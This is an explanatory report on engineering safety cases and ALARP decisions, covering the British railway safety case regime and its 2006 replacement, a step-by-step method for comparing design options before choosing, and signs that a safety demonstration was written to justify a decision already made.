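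An independent review by Jonathan Simcock, an engineering and project specialist, published on 30 November 2026, found that the Ajax vehicles had many design and manufacturing faults and were well short of the quality needed for real operations when the MOD declared them ready. Many of his criticisms repeated those in a 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon, although the programme's leaders had all changed since. Simcock therefore blamed culture and systems more than individuals. He found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers, but did find optimism bias and a failure to listen, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026).

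These findings show officials accepting reassuring evidence too easily when there were strong reasons to keep the programme moving. They do not prove that anyone wrote the Ajax safety case to defend a finished design. The MOD has now added £2.2 billion to the budget, mainly for maintenance and support. Part of the money will pay for an automatic track tensioner, if it passes its trials. The 2021 review had already listed track tension among the sources of noise and vibration.

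## Railways: the British safety case regime from 1994 to 2006

Privatization brought safety cases to Britain's railways. British Rail had run both the tracks and nearly all the trains, so one organization managed the risks where the two met. In April 1994 the government began to split it up. Railtrack took over the tracks and signals, and separate companies later took over the trains and the maintenance. The train operators' drivers now relied on signals that Railtrack controlled, so the companies depended on each other for safety. The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, in force from 28 February that year, required these companies to set out in writing how they would manage safety.

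HSE assessed Railtrack's safety case, but Railtrack assessed and audited those of the train operators. The operators were also Railtrack's customers, since they paid to use its tracks.

A railway safety case mainly described how a company ran its business. Under separate regulations, also from 1994, HSE had to approve new and altered trains, track and equipment item by item. Unlike an offshore safety case, which covers the design of the platform, a railway company's safety case could be thorough and still have little to do with the design of its trains or junctions.

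### The 2000 regulations and the Ladbroke Grove inquiry

On 5 October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. New safety case regulations followed in 2000, before the public inquiry had finished. Under them, HSE assessed every operator's safety case, and Railtrack no longer assessed those of its customers. Companies had to follow the safety management system they described, review the safety case every three years and pay for an annual external audit. They also needed HSE's agreement before making any important change to their arrangements.

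Lord Cullen, who had investigated Piper Alpha, also led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. He published the second part of his report, on the regulation and management of rail safety, on 20 September 2001, and the government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. He had heard complaints about railway safety cases but did not recommend abolishing them.

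### What the safety cases cost

The consultancy BOMEL estimated the regime's cost for HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*, using figures from about half the companies involved. It repeated the results in its *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008). The table gives them in 2003 prices. The average operator is a train, freight or maintenance company, and the track company is Railtrack, later replaced by Network Rail.

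| | Average operator | Heritage railway | Track company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the 1994 safety case | £75,000 | No data | £5 million |
| Getting it accepted | £33,000 | No data | £100,000 |
| Three-year review in 1997 | £44,000 | £6,000 | £500,000 |
| Preparing the 2000 safety case | £83,000 | £4,000 | £1 million |
| Getting it accepted | £40,000 | £1,000 | £50,000 |
| Revisions, per year | £9,000, then £3,600 from 2001 | £80, then £180 from 2001 | £75,000 |
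| Audits, per year | £4,300 | £1,400 | £50,000 |
| Total for 1994 to 2003, with other running costs | £643,000 | £36,000 | £8.1 million |

The whole industry spent £51.6 million over the ten years, including £7.4 million for assessment and audit by HSE, the track company and Railway Safety, an industry body. The change of rules in 2000 accounted for £10.1 million of the total, because companies had to submit complete new safety cases in a year when they would otherwise have done a cheaper review.

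These are rough estimates. HSE thought the track company's figure for preparing its first safety case was very high, and used £1.05 million when it calculated the cost of replacing the regime. The calculation is in the impact assessment attached to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006). It puts the cost to a train or freight operator at between £70,000 and £120,000 for a new safety case, and between £11,000 and £35,000 for a three-year review.

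The assessment lists 52 main-line companies that would move to the new system: Network Rail, 34 train operators, 11 freight operators and 6 large contractors. Eighteen heritage railways also had safety cases, while 130 were exempt. Some smaller contractors and metros had safety cases too, but the assessment does not give a total number.

Neither the assessment's cost estimates nor BOMEL's cost tables give the length of the documents or the number of months HSE took to accept one, but the cost gives a rough idea of the work involved. At the assessment's wage for a middle manager, including overheads, £83,000 would pay for about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of one person's time. It would pay for only about 550 hours at £150 an hour, the rate HSE charged for its inspectors.

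The regime cost little compared with the harm it was meant to prevent. The same assessment estimated that deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding injuries to passengers, cost £154 million a year. Preventing about 3 percent of that harm would have covered the cost of the safety cases, but nobody measured whether they prevented that much.

### The viaduct and the level crossing

Two of the railway cases in HSE's 2003 research on the pitfalls of risk assessment show companies resisting a particular safety measure. In the first, 28 objects had been thrown from trains on a viaduct in 30 months. HSE ordered the company responsible to put up a fence, at a cost of about £100,000. Consultants were then hired to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

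A simple calculation shows how much freedom the consultants had. Suppose that the fence would last 25 years and stop every object, and that each death prevented is worth £2 million, as in the platform example. At the recorded rate, about 280 objects would fall in that time. If p is the chance that a falling object kills someone, the benefit is

B = 280 × p × £2 million = £560 million × p.

With a disproportion factor of 2, the company must build the fence if at least 1 object in 11,200 would kill someone. With a factor of 10, the threshold is 1 in 56,000. The consultants could therefore defend the fence by assuming 1 in 10,000, or reject it by assuming 1 in 100,000. The 28 objects on record are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth. Counting injuries and damage would strengthen the case for the fence.

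The consultants' analysis was a poor way to find out whether the fence was worthwhile, because their task was to support one answer. They did the analysis before the fence was built, and a company may challenge an order it thinks unreasonable. But if the company would have kept opposing the fence whatever they found, their report was a post hoc justification of its refusal.

In the second case, an operator resisted installing barriers at a level crossing, where a road crosses the track. Its own analysis had shown that all three options it considered were practicable, so HSE would expect it to choose the safest. Unless "practicable" meant only "physically possible", the operator had little ground for refusing the barriers.

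The consultants at the viaduct had to produce a particular answer. The operator at the level crossing kept to its position even though its own analysis did not support it. An honest and timely comparison may therefore have no effect on a company that has already decided. Writing it down still helps the regulator, who can ask the operator to explain why it holds a position that its own figures do not support.

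### Why the government replaced safety cases

The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006, known as ROGS, ended the safety case regime. A company must now have a safety management system, meaning its arrangements for identifying and controlling risks. On the main line, a train operator also needs a safety certificate to show that the regulator has accepted its system, and a company that manages track needs a similar safety authorization. Responsibility for rail safety passed from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), in April 2006.

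The main reason for the change was a 2004 European directive that set common safety rules to help create a single market for rail transport. Its certificates had two parts. Part A covered the company's safety management system and was valid across the European Union, while Part B covered the rules of a particular national network. Britain could not keep its own form of permission for main line operators, even though the Department for Transport described the old and new regimes as "broadly comparable in intention and effect". The table sets out how the two regimes differed.

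| | Safety case, 2000 regulations | Certificate or authorization, 2006 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | No expiry date, but a review every three years | Up to five years |
| Changes to arrangements | HSE had to agree to important ones first | The company notifies the regulator |
| Power to revoke | None | The regulator can revoke it |
| Routine checks | Annual external audit | Annual safety report to the regulator |

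The new rules required less detail but were stricter in some respects. A company could now lose its permission, and it had to apply again at least every five years.

The government's other reason was to reduce bureaucracy. It wanted one set of regulations instead of three, and it wanted inspectors to spend less time reading safety cases and more time checking what companies did. It expected this to improve safety but could not estimate by how much. A certificate would cost about 70 percent as much as a new safety case. For a typical train operator that already had a safety case, the forecast over ten years ranged from a saving of £81,000 to an extra cost of £50,000.

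ROGS as a whole was expected to cost businesses between £5.0 million and £9.4 million a year, according to the Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* (2016). Replacing main line safety cases was expected to save money overall, so the expected cost came from other parts of ROGS, such as wider rules on the fitness and fatigue of staff doing safety-critical work.

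European law explains only part of the repeal. The directive let governments exempt metros, trams and heritage railways, and five of the seven options that officials considered would have kept safety cases for metros and heritage lines. The government abolished them there too, which suggests that it did find them cumbersome. But it did not claim that safety cases had failed to control risk, so their repeal is weak evidence that they had failed.

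Safety was also improving in the regime's last years. According to BOMEL, broken rails fell from 444 in 2002 to 227 in 2006. Trains passed red signals 383 times in 2002 and 350 in 2006, but the incidents ranked most dangerous fell from 105 to 18. These figures do not show that safety cases worked either, because the industry was also fitting equipment that automatically brakes a train at a red signal.

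### Approval of new designs

The change in ROGS most relevant to the timing of ALARP arguments may be the replacement of HSE's approval of new equipment with "safety verification" by an independent competent person. The government first planned this change, which did not involve safety cases, only for outside the main line, and later extended it to the main line. Verification applied only to projects that created a new risk or significantly increased an existing one. A large enough company could use one of its own employees as the competent person.

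Light rail operators objected that they could not rely on verification by the builders of a new line, who would be under commercial pressure to hand it over with problems unresolved. Late safety arguments tend to appear in this situation, because by handover the track is laid and the builder wants to be paid. The Department for Transport answered that railway inspectors would make sure everyone complied. The operators later accepted verification in principle for work under their direct control, but this did not settle their worry about work done by others.

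Heritage railways objected because HSE had mostly approved their equipment free of charge, and the smaller ones would now have to pay an outside specialist. The government gave heritage railways and tramways until 2008 to start using the new system. Main line companies stopped using verification under ROGS in 2013 because a European method for assessing the risks of change had replaced it.

### Reviews of the new regulations

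In BOMEL's early survey, 13 of 26 respondents felt that ROGS had already changed how their organization managed safety, and 18 agreed that it had so far maintained safety standards. One train operator reported spending 120 days setting up the new management systems, another 360, and a metro 900, although a freight operator reported none.

GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010) completed the evaluation that BOMEL had begun. According to the Department for Transport, it found that ROGS had met most of its objectives or was on the way to meeting them. The Department's 2016 review drew on a survey with 56 replies, in which 71 percent agreed that ROGS was working well and about 10 percent reported unintended effects. Most of these respondents reporting unintended effects were light railways and operators of slow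 services, some of whom complained of higher costs and more paperwork. Many had never needed a full safety case, so ROGS had added to their paperwork while reducing it for larger companies.

The 2016 review tried to compare the actual costs of ROGS with the forecasts but could not reach a firm conclusion. Some costs were higher than expected and others lower, few companies had replied, and they had counted different things. In 2021, for their *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems*, the Department for Transport and ORR asked whether the costs were proportionate to the benefits, rather than what the costs were. Of those who responded, 74 percent agreed that they were proportionate. But only 32 organizations replied, about 9 percent of those with duties under ROGS, and none was a metro, heritage railway or trade union.

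ORR's most recent review, in 2025, concluded that ROGS still provides a good framework and is meeting its objectives (ORR, *Impact of ROGS*). ROGS was meant to reduce bureaucracy, but ORR still found paperwork to remove. The review's 11 recommendations include abolishing the annual safety reports that main line operators send to ORR, and merging the two parts of the safety certificate. The split certificate has lost much of its purpose now that Britain has left the European Union. The annual reports were never a large expense, since the 2006 assessment allowed three days of a manager's time to write each one.

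### Heavy paperwork and post hoc justification

The railway record contains good evidence that safety cases were expensive and some evidence that companies used arguments to justify positions they had already fixed. It does not show that one caused the other. BOMEL's figures show how much companies spent on their safety cases, but not whether the decisions justified in them had already been made. A company might spend £83,000 comparing real alternatives or describing what it already did.

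There are reasons to suspect a connection. Many of the first safety cases described a railway that was already running, so their writers were bound to spend much of their effort on existing arrangements. Demands for detail had also helped to delay design safety cases offshore, and the same could happen on a railway. The reviews of ROGS mainly covered cost, clarity and general effectiveness. BOMEL came closest to examining the connection when it asked whether ROGS had made a difference to safety decisions. Fourteen of the 26 respondents said it had, giving reasons such as better prioritization and a fresh look at how they managed change. Their answers do not show whether the analysis came before the decisions.

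The viaduct and level crossing cases suggest that post hoc justification does not depend on heavy paperwork, since each was a dispute over a single measure that could have been argued in a few pages. Replacing safety cases with certificates did not remove the opportunity for it either. ROGS still requires companies to assess their risks and decide what to do about them, so a company that does not want to add a safety measure, such as a fence, can still hire consultants to argue that it costs too much.

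## How to compare options before choosing and record the choice

The consultants who studied the viaduct fence had only one answer to support. A project team can avoid this by comparing several designs while it can still build any of them, and by writing down why it chose one. Engineers call the comparison optioneering. ONR outlines it in nine steps, from defining the problem and assembling a study team to recording the decision and its reasons. A team that rejects every option goes back to the requirements and tries again.

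The procedure below has eight steps and emphasizes what the team decides before it sees any results. It suits choices that are novel, complex or especially dangerous. For a familiar hazard, the team can usually follow the established standard and note that it did so.

This section illustrates the steps with a hypothetical water company that is planning a treatment works and has to choose how to disinfect the water. It could use chlorine gas delivered in drums, bleach delivered by tanker, or a weaker bleach made on site by passing electricity through brine. Chlorine gas is toxic and could drift over nearby houses. Delivered bleach gives off chlorine if someone mixes it with acid. Making bleach on site produces hydrogen, which can explode.

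### Step 1: name the decision and its deadline

The team should write the decision as a question with several possible answers. "Which disinfection system should we build?" leaves the choice open, while "Is chlorine gas acceptable?" encourages the team to defend gas. Similarly, Bunn (2018) explains in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities* that a company has not demonstrated ALARP by showing that its preferred option is tolerable or resembles other plants, because it must also consider fundamentally different options.

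The deadline is the last day on which the company could switch options without redoing finished work. Here it is 30 May, when civil engineers start laying out the chemical building. If they start before the company has chosen, they will have to assume one of the systems, and the company may end up with that system by default. This could happen if a manager sets the deadline at the next board meeting because that date is easier to plan around.

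The regulator sets some of the deadlines for nuclear projects. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a typical sequence of submissions. During early design, the operator outlines its options and justifies the ones it has chosen, often in a preliminary safety report. A pre-construction report follows, and by then ONR normally expects the design to be frozen and any later change to be formally controlled. More reports come before commissioning and operation. The early submissions consist mostly of intentions and principles, and the evidence builds up later.

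Staged submissions let a regulator comment while options are still open, but they do not guarantee that operators compare options early. Short projects and established designs may not need a preliminary report. ONR lists ALARP arguments "tagged on" after the decision among the common problems its inspectors find, so some operators evidently submit on schedule but still work out the justification after they have decided.

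The team should also name who will decide. Bunn would leave well-understood choices to the designer and send novel or controversial ones to senior managers. Senior managers can approve a more expensive design, but they may know less about the hazard and feel more pressure from the schedule.

### Step 2: list the options

The list should include the safest design that could work, even if it looks too expensive, and the option of not proceeding. For the water company, not proceeding means buying treated water from a neighbour. ONR also wants operators to consider partial options and combinations, such as installing something simple now for an early benefit and completing a fuller measure later.

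Even a long list of options can be drawn up too late, after earlier decisions have ruled out some alternatives. In Bunn's worked example, engineers designing a gas platform for 50 people in rough seas compare layouts, protective measures and escape routes. But the choice of a single platform was made at an earlier stage, so they can't use this analysis to decide whether to put the living quarters on a separate one.

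Copying the last project is quicker than listing the options. ONR allows this for a series of similar reactors, generally without reopening the old ALARP arguments, if the overall risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the operator makes a suitable case. The operator must still account for differences between sites and lessons from building and running the earlier plant. Suppose the water company used gas at its last works, which stood in open country. The new works is beside a housing estate, so the old argument for gas no longer applies.

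Under the MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a project starts with a generic safety case and then develops it separately for each serious option. When the project eliminates an option, it closes that option's safety case but keeps it for reference. The MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011) adds that the conclusion of an option's report may be that the option cannot be made tolerably safe. Separate safety cases take more work than a single report on the chosen option, but they require someone to study the rejected options as designs in their own right.

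### Step 3: set the criteria before seeing results

Many teams compare options with a scoring table. They mark each option on several criteria, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results. ONR includes weighted criteria in its outline. A table makes the team judge every option on the same points, and anyone can check the sums. But the choice of weights can decide which option scores highest. Suppose the water company's team gives these marks out of 10.

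| | Safety | Cost | Ease of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in drums | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Delivered bleach | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Bleach made on site | 9 | 4 | 5 |

With the same marks, three sets of weights produce three different winners.

| Weights in percent (safety, cost, ease) | Gas in drums | Delivered bleach | Bleach made on site | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 20 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 | Gas in drums |
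| 50, 30, 20 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 | Delivered bleach |
| 70, 20, 10 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | Bleach made on site |

A manager who wants the gas option can raise the weight on cost or, less conspicuously, split cost into purchase price, running costs and schedule and give each a modest weight.

The team should therefore fix and date the weights before anyone marks the options, then vary them afterwards to see when the winner changes. Suppose the weights are 50, 30 and 20. If the team moves weight between cost and safety, delivered bleach stays ahead while safety has about 29 to 60 percent of the total. This range shows readers that its lead over bleach made on site is fragile.

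Fixing the weights early is only a partial safeguard, because an engineer who already knows the options can guess which weights will favour one of them. The safeguard is stronger if somebody outside the project sets the weights, or if the company uses the same ones every time.

A more basic problem with scoring in ALARP work is that the table lets a low price offset danger point by point, whereas a company may refuse a safer option only if the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. In a written argument, the company can apply that test directly and explain doubts that a score would hide, but a skilful writer can also dwell on the favourite's strengths and pass over an awkward criterion. A sensible compromise is to use the table as a checklist and make the decision by written argument.

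The water company's team also fixes the inputs to the ALARP test in advance: a system life of 25 years, £2 million per death prevented and a disproportion factor of 3. It will compare every option with gas in drums, which in this example is established good practice. HSE's policy on ALARP in design, summarised in its *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, calls for a life-cycle approach, so the team also counts the risks of building, supplying, maintaining and dismantling each system.

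### Step 4: screen against good practice

The team next checks each option against current good practice. This takes little effort and saves the team from analysing designs it could never justify. Where one comprehensive standard covers the plant, ONR discourages mixing in parts of others. This also makes it harder to pick the most convenient clause from each.

If an option fails a check, the team should try to fix it before rejecting it, because the fault may be in the sketch rather than the idea. In the first sketch of the delivered bleach system, tankers carrying bleach and acid use the same unloading point, so a driver could connect the wrong hose. The team adds separate, incompatible connections and includes their cost.

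Nor should the team drop a new technology just because there is no standard for it to meet.

### Step 5: estimate risk and cost

The team has to choose between a coarse estimate now and a precise one that may come after the design freeze. The coarse estimate is good enough if the options differ by more than its likely error. If they don't, the team can spend its remaining time reducing the uncertainty that most affects the choice, rather than studying every option in equal depth.

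Risk matrices, which sort hazards by likelihood and severity, are quicker still. Bunn finds them useful for screening but of limited value for major hazards. Nearly all major hazards fall in the most severe rows, and past experience is a poor guide to how often very rare accidents happen. A matrix also rates each hazard separately, but the decision should rest on the total risk.

The water company's team produces these estimates, without discounting. The last three columns compare each option with gas.

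| Option | Lifetime cost | Expected deaths per year | Extra cost | Safety benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in drums | £5.0m | 0.020 | – | – | – |
| Delivered bleach | £6.0m | 0.004 | £1.0m | £0.8m | 1.25 |
| Bleach made on site | £6.7m | 0.002 | £1.7m | £0.9m | 1.9 |

### Step 6: choose

Both bleach systems have a ratio below 3, so both are reasonably practicable. HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is cheaper, so the company should make its bleach on site. The scoring table, with the weights the team fixed, put delivered bleach first, but the legal test takes priority over the scores.

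As on the offshore platform, the result depends on the baseline. Compared with delivered bleach, the on-site system costs another £0.7 million for £0.1 million of benefit, a ratio of 7, and fails the test. But the team chose its baseline before it knew which option that choice would favour. To change the baseline later, the team would need a reason other than the result the new one gives.

The result also depends on the estimate for gas. If the true figure is half the estimate, the on-site system's ratio rises to 4.25, which is only 1.4 times the disproportion factor. Because the estimates may be out by a factor of two, the ratio would not be a compelling reason to reject the safer system under the UKOPA checklist's rule.

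### Step 7: record dissent and rejected options

ONR considers it important to document, during design, the options an operator rejected as well as those it adopted. Some of this detail can later move into supporting files. Using meeting minutes instead of a separate decision record saves work, but minutes often mix several subjects and leave out what everyone in the room already knew.

The decision record should state any disagreement in the words of the person who raised it. Including that person's name lets others follow up the objection, but junior staff may then keep quiet. A company can let them object through someone outside the project, who records the objection without naming them.

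### Step 8: state what would reopen the choice

Finally, the team should record which new facts would make it reconsider its choice, with numbers where possible. A statement such as "We will keep this under review" doesn't commit anyone to act. Listing too many facts would prevent the project from settling on a design, so the team should include only those that could change the choice. The water company's record might look like the example below, with people's names where the example gives job titles.

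| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which disinfection system to build at the new works |
| Date and version | 21 May, version 1; decision due by 30 May |
| Author and decision-maker | Process safety engineer; engineering director |
| Favourite at the start | Delivered bleach, which operators know from two other works |
| Criteria, fixed on 2 April | 25-year life; £2m per death prevented; disproportion factor of 3; comparison with gas in drums |
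| Evidence available | Outline layouts, suppliers' quotations, risk estimates good to a factor of two; no study yet of how hydrogen would disperse |
| Choice | Bleach made on site: the safest option, with a cost-benefit ratio of 1.9 |
| Options rejected | Gas: ten times the risk. Delivered bleach: £0.7m cheaper but twice the risk. Not building: the neighbouring company cannot meet summer demand |
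| Dissent | Operations manager: "We are paying £0.7m for very little extra safety, and my staff have never maintained this equipment." |
| Untested assumption | Hydrogen will disperse without fans if the tanks stand outdoors |
| Reopen if | The on-site system's cost passes £7.7m; better data put the risk from gas below 0.013 deaths a year; or the hydrogen study puts the on-site risk above 0.004 |

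Several of these fields make later rewriting visible. If someone cites a hydrogen study from August as a reason for the choice, a reader can see from the date and the list of evidence that the team did not have it in May. The list of rejected options makes it hard to claim later that there was no alternative. An investigator can see from the author's name whom to ask. Version numbers help only if the company keeps every version, so a correction should be a new entry with its own date and reason.

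The untested assumption needs its own line in the record because people forget that it was never tested. ONR has seen safety cases in which a writer assumed early on that two safety systems were far enough apart to survive the same fire, and it was treated as fact in later chapters. MOD values written safety decisions partly because its staff change jobs so often, and its legal adviser recommends keeping safety documents for five years after the equipment's disposal.

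### Challenging the argument while building it

A team can follow all eight steps and still look mainly for evidence that its choice is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineering researcher at MIT, has made this criticism of safety cases in general. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) takes three weaknesses from Leveson's work (confirmation bias, safety cases written after the design is complete, and safety cases treated as paperwork) and matches them to Haddon-Cave's findings on the Nimrod. Writing the safety case late makes confirmation bias more likely, because a finished design adds to the pressure to show that it is safe.

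Other researchers have proposed new notations and software for these problems. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are adequate and changes the working process instead. His method has six stages:

1. The developers write one level of the argument that they have controlled the risks.
2. They look for serious challenges to it.
3. They decide how to answer each challenge. They can rebut it, change the system or the argument, justify their confidence in a doubtful item, set requirements for operators, or plan to monitor the system in use.
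4. They carry out those answers, then return to the first stage for the next level of detail.
5. People who did not write the safety case review it, preferably at several milestones.
6. The owner monitors the system and updates the safety case when something changes.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The developers first list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. They then challenge their own list and add a fourth hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, after finding a report of such reactions to earlier pumps. They also ask whether users might modify the pump, and answer with tests showing that it is tamper-proof.

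In the example, the developers use self-criticism to repair their argument, but none of their challenges leads them to change the pump. They already have test results, and they define their subject as the pump shipped to wholesalers. Hawkins allows for design changes, and a team could apply the first four stages to each option before choosing. At the water company, someone might object that a fan could fail and let hydrogen collect indoors. If they raised this in May, moving the tanks outside would cost almost nothing, whereas it would cost a great deal once the building is up.

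The method also relies on developers to challenge their own work, which is difficult for people who believe in it. Independent review helps, and so does keeping a history of the challenges and answers, as Hawkins recommends. He leaves validating the method on more complex systems and with independent developers to future work.

### How a team could defeat these safeguards

A team that has already made up its mind can stage the whole procedure by holding the workshop, fixing the weights, noting a mild objection and dating everything correctly. The dates prove only when somebody wrote each note, and the team may have decided earlier. Asking each member to write down a favourite at the start makes staging harder, because the private notes may reveal a decision that the official record presents as still open. This safeguard fails if the members agree on a story first.

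People can also design an option so that it will be rejected. Suppose an engineer adds a spare generator that the on-site system doesn't need, at a cost of £1.5 million. The option's ratio rises to 3.6, and the company can reject it. An auditor would find each figure in the calculation correct, because the fault is in the design. The company can guard against this by giving every option an advocate with the time and authority to improve it, or by letting an outsider, such as an operator from a different plant, add one option to the list. Both cost money, and an advocate who reports to the project manager may not try very hard.

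A genuine comparison may also fail to reach the officials who scrutinise a project's spending. Under MOD's 2011 guidance, a project compares the safety of its options before Main Gate, the approval that commits most of the money. Safety specialists review the full report, but the spending officials see only the business case, with a short summary of the report. That summary could reduce a strong objection to the cheapest option to a single sentence. Giving those officials the one-page decision record, including any dissent, would be a simple remedy.

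### Evidence on whether these methods work

Nobody has shown by experiment that this procedure leads to safer designs, and there is little evidence for safety cases in general. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in the British car, aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries. They concluded that these industries had adopted safety cases because stating safety reasoning openly seemed obviously better, not because anyone had tested them. They found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Authorities certify airliners without requiring safety cases, and aviation has an extremely low accident rate. A more favourable study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the sector accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, which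 is weaker evidence than showing that they reduce accidents.

Sujan and colleagues relied on quick literature reviews by experts in each industry, checked by other experts and at a workshop, so they may have missed some studies. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reach much the same conclusion in *Safety Cases*. They accept confirmation bias as a credible objection but reject the claim that developers only write safety cases at the end. Hawkins's later paper is consistent with this, since he treats late writing as a common fault but not a universal one.

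Habli and colleagues also say the question is hard to answer because major accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice for comparison. They suggest that researchers first set out the steps by which a method is supposed to improve safety, then test those steps. For aircraft software, researchers could compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the records that the usual software standard requires. They would check whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count software-related safety events over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to familiar braking software but help with an aircraft that taxis itself. They did not run the study, and they doubt that industry would fund it.

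They add that an invented case study can illustrate a method but cannot show how well it works elsewhere. This applies to both Hawkins's insulin pump and the water company. The case for fixing criteria early and keeping dated records rests on reasoning about how people go wrong, and on a one-page record taking very little effort.

A company can at least test itself by counting how often a comparison overturns the favourite that the team wrote down at the start. If the favourite really is the best option four times out of five, the chance that 20 accurate comparisons would all confirm it is

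0.8²⁰ = about 1 percent.

If the company's engineers pick the best option 19 times out of 20, the chance that 20 comparisons in a row will all confirm their choice is 36 percent. An unbroken run of confirmations therefore doesn't prove that the comparisons were staged, but it is a good reason to have an outsider repeat a few of them.

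## How to tell whether a demonstration was written backwards from its conclusion

An inspector, an insurer or a buyer's engineer usually sees an ALARP demonstration only when it is finished. By then the calculations are consistent and the chosen design comes out best. The reviewer has to use the document, and anything else the company agrees to provide, to work out whether the analysis came before the choice.

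### What nuclear inspectors look for

ONR's 2022 guide to safety cases lists common problems for inspectors. One is an ALARP argument "tagged on" after the company has made its decisions. ONR thought such a company unlikely to meet the standard if it had also considered too few options or picked an unsuitable one. A related problem starts earlier, when a company short of time chooses a course of action without looking at the viable alternatives. Its safety case may then be technically correct but wrong for the circumstances.

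Other items on the list concern evidence. Some companies use probabilistic safety analysis, the nuclear industry's form of QRA, to justify "doing nothing" instead of improving the plant. The analysis can look impressive even when it is based on little data, and the summary managers read may not mention this. Experts usually favour the safety case, although they should sometimes conclude that a plant needs more work. Companies also move problems they should already have solved into an action plan with uncertain dates.

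ONR replaced the guide in June 2026, after a government review called for simpler safety cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the regulator wants documents that operators use, not ones written mainly to satisfy it. The new guide keeps most of the warnings in shorter form and changes "tagged on" to "bolted on". It drops the item about viable options, but ONR's separate guide on ALARP still covers that point.

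Sound safety cases can show some of the same symptoms. Experts may approve a plant because it is good, and an action plan may be an honest account of unfinished work. A reviewer therefore needs to know what else could explain each symptom and what further evidence would show which explanation is right.

### The signs, strongest first

A sign is strong if honest demonstrations rarely show it. The order below is a judgement, not a measurement.

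The reviewer should check the dates first. If a company ordered its equipment in June and analysed the alternatives in September, the analysis cannot have influenced the order, though it may still be a late record of earlier reasoning. On older plant there may be no earlier record to find. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, draw on their work as safety consultants and report that the designers of much existing plant never wrote down how they meant to keep it safe, so later engineers have to infer it from the equipment. To tell whether the reasoning predates the order, the reviewer should ask for sketches, quotations and emails from the time of the choice, in their original electronic form. The reviewer should also check the contract's cancellation terms, because a company that could cancel cheaply in August could still have changed the design then.

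A demonstration is also suspect if every rejected option is plainly inferior. Real alternatives are usually better than the chosen design in some respect, if only price. However, the company may have eliminated the serious alternatives earlier, be repeating a recent plant, or have bought a licensed process. In the last case, as Rushton and Finch explain, changes that breach the licence can add a good deal of time and trouble. The reviewer can ask who proposed each option and whether any supplier priced it. The reviewer can also have an outside engineer spend an afternoon improving the weakest option. If it then comes close to the chosen design, the company had not tried very hard to develop it.

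Results that fall just inside the criterion are worth checking, although a single close result means little. Suppose one in ten honest rejections of a safety measure would fall within 10 percent of the limit. Five in a row would all do so about once in 100,000 times if the calculations were independent, but they may not be, since they often share an accident frequency. Risk estimates can also legitimately cluster just below a target because designers improved the plant until it met the target and then stopped. They may have stopped too soon, but they did use the analysis. Earlier versions of the calculation will usually show whether the company got under the limit by changing the design or by changing the inputs.

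Some demonstrations itemize the costs of a rejected measure, including training days, but list only deaths prevented as a benefit. HSE also counts savings to the emergency services, and ONR usually expects companies to include clean-up and wider economic harm if an accident could spread beyond the site. The imbalance can be innocent, because suppliers quote prices for equipment while avoided losses have to be estimated. It helps to check how the company costed the option it wanted. If it left out training and downtime there but counted them for the rejected measure, it was applying two standards.

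Sensitivity tests can omit the inputs that matter. HSE says companies often know little about the frequency of accidents and the number of deaths. An analyst who varies the discount rate and the price of steel but never the accident frequency has tested the wrong inputs, perhaps only because the company's template listed them. The reviewer can ask for the spreadsheet and change the frequency in a few minutes, and the company's reaction may be as informative as the new result.

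A weaker sign is that no design change can be traced to the analysis. This would also happen if the first design was good, or if engineers dealt with safety as they drew and left the formal assessment little to correct, as on Stephens and Round's pilot project. Superseded drawings can distinguish these cases from a design that nobody questioned. If an early drawing has the control room beside the compressors and a later one moves it away, someone was thinking about explosions, even if the final report doesn't mention them.

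The weakest sign is that the authors had no access to the designers. Outside consultants may have written the whole document from drawings, a habit that the Nimrod Review criticised. But outsiders can also be more independent, and the designers may have done their own comparison before the consultants arrived. The list of queries that the authors sent to the project team is worth requesting, because it can show whether they asked why the team had rejected an option, and got an answer, or only asked for the equipment list.

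### Questions to put to the company

The most useful question a reviewer can ask the engineers is what result would have changed the design. A good answer is specific, such as a price below which the company would have bought the safer system. "The analysis confirmed our approach" is a poor answer. The reviewer should ask each engineer separately, preferably before they reread the report. A vague answer from one person proves little, since people forget, but if nobody on the team can name such a result, there probably wasn't one.

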